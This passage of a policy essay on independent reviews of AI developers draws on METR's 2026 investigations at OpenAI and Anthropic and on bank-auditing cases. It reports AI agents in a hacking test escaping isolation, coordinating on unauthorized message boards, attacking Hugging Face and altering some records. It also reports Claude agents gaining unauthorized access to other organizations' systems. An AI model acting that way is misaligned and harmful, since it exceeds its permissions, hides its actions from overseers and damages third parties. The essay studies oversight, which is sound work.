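That rule is reasonable for a company with lawyers, but it would be dangerous for the employee in the hypothetical case, who might have stopped checking an old email account out of fear. In an AI review, silence should count as a refusal. Showing the material only to the company's lawyers would also protect the employee less than it protects DuckDuckGo, because the accused leaders may be instructing those lawyers. Even a summary could identify the source. If only five people could have seen a particular screen on a given evening, including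 the date would narrow the search to them.

Too little access would be unfair to the leaders, though. Suppose the reviewer concluded, on the employee's word alone, that the chief executive had used the model to write campaign material on March 3. The chief executive might be able to show that a scheduled test for political manipulation took place that evening, but only if they knew the date.

The Acme example suggests a way to be fair to both the company and the employee. The reviewer could use the employee's report only to decide where to look, and base any finding on transcripts and logs. The company would see those records and could respond to them without needing the employee's statement. The reviewer could also request several weeks of records so that the request did not reveal the date.

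This doesn't work if the records are missing. The employee's account might then be the main evidence, and the reviewer would have to either disclose enough of it for the company to respond or report that the evidence was inconclusive. The reviewer should explain this to the employee at the start and have them state in writing what the reviewer may tell the company.

### What has to be ready in advance

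If the employee had reported the campaign on September 1 and the reviewer had taken 68 days to sign the first three agreements, the review would have begun on November 8, too late to affect a US general election that month. The reviewer would have to finish most of this work before any allegation arrived to be able to start within days of one.

| Task | The Google search committee | What an AI review would need beforehand |
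|---|---|---|
| **Choosing people** | First three appointed 47 days after the judgment, the other two in May | A standing panel of reviewers who have passed background and conflict checks |
| **Services, confidentiality and indemnity agreements** | 68 days | Standard forms, signed by reviewers and their staff when they join the panel |
| **Access agreement** | First draft after 83 days, unsigned after 103 | A signed agreement with each developer covering model weights, access logs and transcripts |
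| **Security** | No named contact 32 days after the request | An approved security plan, and named contacts at the developer |
| **Money** | 20 days from first invoice to payment | A fund that the developer has already paid into |
| **Rules on what the company may see** | 28 days from the first filing to the ruling | Written rules that protect informants, and someone to settle disputes within a day or two |
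| **Staff testimony and later jobs** | Proposed rules after four and a half months | The same rules for staff as for reviewers |

These times probably overstate how long a single review would take to set up. Google's committee has to design data licences, vet competitors and work for years, so it needs offices, managers and an annual budget. A reviewer checking one allegation could manage with a small team. Google's committee also had no emergency to respond to.

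An AI review would be harder to prepare in other ways. Google was under a court order when it negotiated, but a developer that nobody has accused has little reason to agree to these terms unless a law requires them. The security contact the developer names in advance could also turn out to be one of the accused. Two contacts in different parts of the company would be safer, with at least one reporting to the independent directors.

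The appointing authority must wait for an allegation before it can decide which models, dates and people the review covers, and check that the chosen reviewers have no ties to the accused. If everything else is in place, this might take a day or two. The developer and the panel should rehearse, perhaps once a year, by having a reviewer retrieve a harmless set of logs. Otherwise they might discover during a real review that the reviewer's account does not work, or that the developer deletes its logs after 30 days.

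## Outside researchers admitted to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and let them into its offices the same day. Google's search committee had needed 68 days to reach the same stage. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October.

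The outside researchers' work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest real trial of early review at frontier AI developers. Both companies agreed to let the researchers in without an order from a court or regulator, and both could remove material from the published reports.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

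METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, covers both the attack and the terms of the review. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood as a contractor. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
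2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The day before, METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions in a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a fair question but also the one whose answer was most likely to make OpenAI's models look better.

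The agreement did not cover three other topics in METR's post: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for fixing the problem were also out of scope.

OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a shared software store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The researchers could not verify the first date. OpenAI has said publicly that agents used unauthorized message boards during training from May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after July 13. The review therefore missed much of what came before and after the attack. In the employee's case, a chief executive who could set the dates could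 leave out the weeks of the campaign work.

The researchers had good access within those limits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times at their request. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

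METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so three people could not have read them in six days.

METR's researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and took some time to notice its mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. If a developer's leaders were under suspicion, a reviewer would have even more reason not to rely on a model those leaders controlled.

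### How the return visits changed the findings

OpenAI and METR had planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the researchers back twice.

| Dates | Purpose | Transcripts available | Limit on use of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 29–31** | The planned review | About 285 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| **August 5–6** | Questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets, and more experiments | About 285 | 180 million tokens a minute |
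| **August 15–16** | Filling gaps in the evidence | About 1,300 | 400 million tokens a minute |

OpenAI had picked the original 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers pointed out in their second private report that this evidence was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent in the test that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

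The researchers checked the larger set by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The agents under review had altered some of the records, although the alterations METR found were small.

The extra evidence corrected at least one misunderstanding. The agents often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the researchers first took to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the August 15 visit, the researchers learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that was assigning work to many of the others. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly.

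If the review had ended on July 31 as planned, it would have been based on just over a fifth of the transcripts. An official who sent a reviewer to check the employee's allegation should therefore be careful with a quick report that found nothing, because the reviewer may have seen the wrong logs. A random check like METR's would help if the sample came from records that the accused leaders had not selected.

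### Redactions and tone

OpenAI had a redaction right, meaning its contract let it remove non-public information from METR's published report. The exception was the general scope and terms of the review, which OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR marked these removals and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This arrangement seems reasonable because it let OpenAI protect its secrets while showing readers roughly where it had done so.

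The effect on METR's choice of words is harder to judge. OpenAI commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR says in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

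METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers cannot tell which passages it affected. It probably did not affect the number of agents reported in the attack. Descriptions of how serious something was are more likely to have been affected, and an official would rely heavily on their wording. For example, "we found no misuse" and "we could not rule out misuse" can both be true of the same logs.

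### Was the early access worth the terms?

METR argues that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI was still investigating the incident, so its staff could answer questions and collect data as they worked on it. OpenAI also benefited, since it drew on METR's findings for its own report, which METR did not see before publication.

The process took 28 days from the agreement to the published report. If the employee had reported the campaign on September 1 and a review had taken the same time, the official would have had an answer by September 29, in time to act before a November election.

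However, the report covers a narrow range of dates, and OpenAI controlled the terms. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't show whether that week was unusual. The agreement also excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response, so the report contains little about the company's own conduct, which an official investigating a developer's leaders would care about most.

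I think the trade was a good one for this incident, because the alternative was probably no outside review at all.

### METR's own rules and record

METR could start quickly at OpenAI partly because the two had already worked together. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

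METR has also tested the systems that developers use to watch their own agents. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test at Anthropic, published in March, and another at OpenAI, published in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer with this experience would know better than most where a developer's records might be unreliable.

METR is funded by donations and also accepts access and tokens from the companies it assesses. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from developers, but it still needs their permission to review them. Its footnote about OpenAI suggests that needing permission can also influence a reviewer.

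That influence has limits. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. METR thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for a much deeper investigation. But METR had criticized an argument, and a company's leaders might be less forgiving of a reviewer who accused them personally.

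Keeping a review confidential also depends on the reviewer's security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An employee's allegation would need at least this much protection.

METR (2026) disclosed in an August security update that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case. A file containing an unproven accusation against a chief executive would be a tempting target for attackers.

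### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly eight times the labour three people could have put in over six days at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

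The team interviewed about 15 employees. It also reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR could also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers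 more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A reviewer who sees both the public and private versions of a document can tell the public when they give different impressions, as METR did here. The difference was small, though, and Anthropic had provided the private version itself. Leaders who were secretly misusing a model would be very unlikely to describe the misuse in either version of a risk report.

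### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely, including the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

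METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It did so in a statement at the top of the report and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models faster would be valuable to its competitors, and publishing them could increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers had to accept Anthropic's judgement about which details were dangerous.

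They also had to accept METR's interpretation. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, for example, that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

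Public redactions would matter less in a confidential review of the employee's allegation, because the official would not plan to publish the report, but the official would need the full version. METR gave its private reports to OpenAI, the company under review, whereas a compliance monitor's report normally goes to prosecutors and the company at the same time.

### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders could see this material and report their conclusions.

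Six METR employees now work with equipment and office space from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of government examiners who work inside the largest banks.

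Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

This is a clear improvement on a right to redact anything non-public. That right still applied to the assessment METR published in November, perhaps because the work had begun in August. The exception for privileged material could still be a problem in the employee's case. If the company's lawyers had already looked into the chief executive's use of the model, the exception could cover their notes, which might be the most revealing documents the company has.

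Evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, EconoTimes reported. Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the data.

### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

Anthropic has also had agent incidents, and on July 30 it disclosed three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

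Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

The prospect of an outside review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had examined the evidence. The episode also shows that a company searching in good faith can easily miss relevant records. METR is due to investigate the Claude incidents, but its home page featured no report on them as of December 5, 2026.

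### When the leaders are the suspects

The suspects in the OpenAI and Claude incidents were AI agents. Nobody at either company had an obvious personal reason to protect them, although both companies had reputations to defend. METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research involved no accusations. None of these reviews tested what happens when the leaders who grant access are accused.

OpenAI told METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR's researchers saw no sign that this was false. They could reasonably give that statement some weight. But if the chief executive were accused of misusing a model, the same assurance might come from someone who worked for the chief executive. The company's leaders could also refuse to let the researchers return after an unwelcome first report, and METR needed two return visits to get most of its transcripts.

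Developers could also refuse any review. Suppose officials receive 1,000 allegations, 50 of them true, and ask each accused developer to accept a voluntary review. If 80% of the innocent developers agree but only 10% of the guilty ones do, reviewers will visit 760 innocent developers and 5 guilty ones. They will miss the other 45 guilty developers, however well they work.

The officials would learn something from the refusals, because 45 of the 235 developers that refused, or about 19%, would be guilty. That is well above the 10% threshold for acting publicly in the earlier example, where H was nine times F. But about four in five of the developers that refused would be innocent.

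## What makes a reviewer trusted and effective

If a developer lets a reviewer in, the official still has to decide whether to believe the report. A reviewer is trusted if people believe the report, trustworthy if the report deserves belief, and effective if the reviewer helps uncover the truth and get someone to act on it.

A reviewer can be trusted, right or effective without being the other two. In 2010 and 2011, the consulting firm Promontory wrote reports for New York's bank regulator about a client, Standard Chartered. The regulator trusted the reports enough to use them in its settlement with the bank, but later concluded that Promontory had softened them to suit the bank. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos was right but not trusted. He warned the Securities and Exchange Commission for years that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but the agency failed to stop Madoff before the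 scheme collapsed in 2008. Lawrence Tomlinson's report on RBS was effective but neither trusted nor right. The bank rejected it and a later review did not support its main accusation, but that review might not have happened without the report.

A reviewer who is trusted but not trustworthy is probably the most dangerous kind for the official. An official who believes a false all-clear will stop looking for problems, and may be worse off than with no review.

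### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside reviewers honest comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a lenient one. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking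 all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks.
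4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

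| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit** | About 29% | About 5% |
| **Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors** | 73% | 39% |
| **Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to back-checks** | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors mostly invented readings slightly below the limit, presumably because these attracted less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

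Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding better auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where qualified reviewers are scarce and changing their incentives may be easier than replacing them.

Pollution also fell at the plants with the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. Closure warnings and power cuts made up less than 10% of its responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a plant expected punishment. An honest AI reviewer might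 similarly achieve little if the appointing authority had a reputation for doing nothing.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomized that step. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if auditors and back-checkers start to collude.

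### From hundreds of audits to one review

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy in a single review of an AI developer. The accuracy bonus would be much harder, because the report has to be checked against a correct answer. In Gujarat, a second team could get that answer by sampling the same chimney. An AI reviewer might have to judge whether some transcripts show a real campaign of political manipulation or a test for it, and honest experts could disagree about that.

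Occasional back-checks would also deter reviewers less than checking every review. Suppose a reviewer caught softening a report would lose $500,000 in future work, and a second reviewer would notice the softening 80% of the time. With a 20% chance of a check, the expected loss from softening is $80,000. Checking every review would raise it to $400,000. A job at the developer could be worth more than either amount, so the reviewer would also need to be barred from taking one.

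### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In 2010, allegations emerged that US mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. Two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, ordered 14 servicers, and later two more, to hire independent consultants to find the borrowers the servicers had harmed and recommend compensation. According to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), the servicers proposed the consultants and the regulators vetted them. The OCC dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence.

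The original orders allowed 120 days for the work. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that more than a year later, consultants had finished about 14% of the files at the servicers that were first to settle. The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012, and they expected to need at least $2 billion more. The OCC estimated that all this work would lead to about $1.2 billion in compensation. From January 2013, the regulators ended the review at all but one servicer. The servicers whose reviews ended instead paid $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, without establishing which of them had been harmed. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000.

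The main cause was probably bad planning rather than dishonesty. One borrower's file could exceed 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. The regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance while the work was under way, but let each consultant design its own review. One used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. The share of files with financial harm ranged from zero at two servicers to 23.9% at another, though the consultants at the two with zero had finished fewer than 5% of the files. Nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the servicers' conduct and how much from the consultants' methods. Having two consultants review the same few hundred files would have been an inexpensive way to find out.

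How the consultants were chosen and paid made the results harder to trust. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), the OCC lawyer Daniel Stipano said the agency had not hired them itself because competitive bidding would have taken too long. Doing the work in-house, he said, might have required three or four times as many staff. But he admitted that the OCC would take a different approach if it could start again.

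Two of the firms had expected to earn $5 million to $8 million. The seven firms received about $2 billion in total, including $927.5 million for Promontory, according to HousingWire's *The billion-dollar black eye for the independent foreclosure review*. Promontory had to hire hundreds of people for the job, which Alan Blinder, one of its founders, reportedly described as outside its "sweet spot".

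The consultants also could not contact borrowers directly. *OCC Says Independent Consultants Can't Contact Borrowers* (2011) reports a Promontory manager's Senate testimony that reviewers who needed more information had to ask the servicer to get it. The reviewers therefore relied on the company under review to get information from the people it might have harmed.

### New York's cases against bank consultants

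Promontory's work for Standard Chartered is a clearer example of a reviewer giving in to a client. The bank had hidden Iranian customers' involvement in payments through New York, and in 2010 its lawyers hired Promontory to review its past transactions. Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project. The firm told investigators that it had always exercised independent judgment, but *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2015) quotes emails that suggest otherwise. One analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

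Many of the changes were small. Promontory's draft had identified transactions "that should be called to the attention of authorities". At the bank's suggestion, Promontory changed this to say that the transactions might interest the authorities. It removed the names of certain branches because the bank feared more questions from regulators. It included a chart of falling violations at the bank's Jersey branch but left out the charts for Dubai, where potential violations had risen more than eightfold in three years.

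The bank's lawyers had a plausible defence for some of these edits. They said that the US sanctions office preferred to avoid the word "violation", and that Promontory should not make legal judgments. But together, the edits made the bank look better and the regulator less likely to ask questions.

Promontory settled for $15 million and agreed that for six months it would not take on new work requiring the regulator's confidential information. It accepted that some of its work had not met the regulator's current requirements, but continued to defend its independence, according to the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists.

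New York had already acted against two larger firms. In 2013, Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and accept a one-year ban on new consulting work at banks the department regulated. It had removed an anti-money-laundering recommendation from its report on Standard Chartered, mainly because the bank objected. In 2014, PwC paid $25 million and its regulatory consulting arm accepted a two-year ban. Under pressure from Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, PwC had deleted a warning that the bank had been stripping information about sanctioned countries from payment messages. In all three cases, the bank or its lawyers had hired the consultant and could ask for changes before the regulator saw the report.

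Standard Chartered's next reviewer, unlike the previous one, reported directly to the regulator. Lawsky (2012) announced this monitor in *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered*. The monitor found failures in the bank's money laundering checks that the bank had not disclosed. In August 2014 the bank paid another $300 million and had to suspend some of its dollar business.

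Promontory also reviewed RBS. This time a regulator chose the firm, four months after New York had begun investigating Promontory, and its report was highly critical. The contrast between the two projects fits the result from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them, though two projects in different countries are weak evidence.

### The Ashcroft contract

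A reviewer can also be too close to the official who makes the appointment. In September 2007, Christopher Christie, the US attorney for New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft to monitor Zimmer, a maker of replacement hips and knees that was settling accusations of paying kickbacks to surgeons. Ashcroft had been Christie's boss as Attorney General.

The ABA Journal's *Ashcroft Contract Leads to Justice Department Policy Review* reports that the contract was worth $28 million to $52 million over 18 months and that no other firm could bid for it. Ashcroft's firm could charge up to $895 an hour for individual services, plus a flat $750,000 for its senior leaders, according to the Daily Herald. Christie defended the choice, citing Ashcroft's integrity and experience, and said the bill would be lower if Zimmer cooperated.

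At a congressional hearing in March 2008, Ashcroft denied even the appearance of a conflict and said that the work "did not cost taxpayers one thin dime" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ashcroft No conflict over monitoring deal*, 2008). But Zimmer was paying the fees, and a company that needs a prosecutor's goodwill is in a poor position to dispute them.

The problem was that one official could award a very large contract to a former superior without anyone else's approval. A letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2008) raised this concern in January. Nobody had accused either man of wrongdoing, and there was no sign that Ashcroft's findings about Zimmer were wrong. Morford's March memo barred US attorneys from choosing monitors on their own and required the Deputy Attorney General's office to approve each one.

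### Seven conditions and their costs

These cases suggest seven conditions for a reviewer at an AI developer:

1. The company does not control who the reviewer is.
2. The reviewer's pay does not depend on the result.
3. The reviewer has the technical skill to do the work.
4. The reviewer has a right to see the evidence.
5. Staff can speak to the reviewer in private.
6. The reviewer has a duty to report obstruction.
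7. Someone else checks the reviewer's work later.

A random draw from a panel of approved reviewers would satisfy the first condition. It would also prevent an official from picking a friend, as long as the official did not control who joined the panel. The developer could still object if the person drawn had a specific conflict, such as a lawsuit against the chief executive. However, the draw may select someone who doesn't know the developer's systems well, which matters if the review has to finish within a few weeks.

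Paying by the hour gives reviewers a reason to prolong their work, as may have happened in the Foreclosure Review, while a fixed fee gives them a reason to be less thorough. Gujarat addressed this by paying a flat fee that covered the full cost of the work and using back-checks. AI developers could all pay into a fund that pays reviewers a fixed amount for each stage of a review. Developers that never face an allegation would resent this, but a company under review would have no bill to dispute. A bonus for finding misconduct would be a mistake because it would reward reviewers for interpreting innocent tests as misuse.

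A right to evidence is only useful if someone enforces it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. Some claimed the rule did not apply to them. METR has no right to evidence and depends on developers' consent. Giving AI reviewers this right would let more outsiders reach model weights and trade secrets, so a written work plan should limit it, and the appointing authority should have to approve any extension.

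Private conversations would let staff say things they would not say in front of the company's lawyers. The reviewer could interview perhaps 20 people who work with the model, to avoid exposing the employee who made the allegation. That would take several days. Some of them might have grudges against the accused, so the reviewer should look for records that confirm what they say.

Obstruction can include asking for changes to a report as well as refusing to hand over logs. Standard Chartered influenced Promontory's reports largely by requesting changes of wording, and the regulator learned the details only after collecting thousands of documents. A reviewer of an AI developer should keep every draft and a list of the changes the company requested, with the company's reasons, and give both to the appointing authority. The company's lawyers would probably become more guarded as a result. The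 reviewer also needs some discretion in judging what counts as obstruction, since a missing log may have been deleted routinely.

A second reviewer could later check the work by examining a sample of the same records without knowing the first reviewer's conclusions. The main drawback is a higher risk of leaks. If each person who knows about the allegation has a 1% chance of leaking it, going from four people to eight raises the chance of a leak from about 4% to about 8%. The second review could wait until secrecy matters less, as long as the developer keeps the records.

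### Experts with ties to the developers

Technical skill is the condition that conflicts most with independence. Banking had a milder version of this problem. Industry sources quoted in American Banker's *Foreclosure Reviews Exorbitant for Banks, Gold Mines for Consultants* said that few independent firms both understood mortgage servicing and could handle the Foreclosure Review. Stipano told the Senate Banking Committee that it was unrealistic to expect consultants to have no past ties to a bank. The OCC had no written standards for independence, but in the Foreclosure Review it ruled out firms that would be reviewing their own work or had argued on a servicer's behalf.

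The pool of experts on frontier AI is much smaller. Much of the relevant knowledge, such as how a developer stores its transcripts or how a model behaves partway through training, is hard to get without working at one of a few companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. This experience makes them better at their jobs and does not show that either is biased. But people who heard that a former employee had cleared a developer in secret might reasonably have doubts.

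Shares are a more serious problem than a past job. Developers often pay technical staff partly in equity, and people can keep it after they leave. Suppose a reviewer still has $2 million of shares in the developer, and a finding of misuse would cut the value of those shares by 10%. Reporting the misuse would cost the reviewer $200,000. A reviewer with shares in a competitor might have the opposite incentive. The simplest rule is that reviewers cannot own shares in any frontier AI developer. Panel members would have to sell before they joined, because shares in a private company can be difficult to sell at short notice.

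Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. A researcher may need a developer's permission to study its next model, or free use of its models for unrelated work. An academic may have students who want jobs there. Some experts also have strong public views about whether these companies should exist, which would give the accused leaders reason to object to them as reviewers.

Later employment may be the hardest conflict of interest to deal with. Members of Google's technical committee can't work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave, but they have years of committee work to make up for it. If a one-year ban meant giving up a job paying $1 million a year, few experts would accept it for one six-week review without a very large fee. A permanent reviewer who did ten reviews before leaving would lose the same $1 million once, or $100,000 per review.

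A mixed team could reduce the problem. One member with recent experience at a developer would explain the systems, and two without such ties would decide what the evidence showed and sign the report. The expert could still mislead the other two, for example by telling them that a gap in the logs was normal. Those two would need to test important claims themselves or check them with a second expert who had worked elsewhere.

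The OCC's rule against reviewing one's own work would also be worth adopting. Someone who helped build a developer's logging system could explain it to the team but should not decide whether the logs are complete.

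## Who could order a review of an AI developer today

Even a well-chosen reviewer needs someone with the power to order the review. Courts cannot do so until there is a case, and a solvent American AI developer does not meet the triggers for a bankruptcy examiner or a British section 166 review. As of December 2026, the official could instead try the European Commission, a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the developer's own board.

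### The European Commission's powers on paper

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

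The usual first step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask a developer for whatever it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a developer's model under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk" to the EU, which roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel typically prompts the second kind of evaluation, but the article does not require one.

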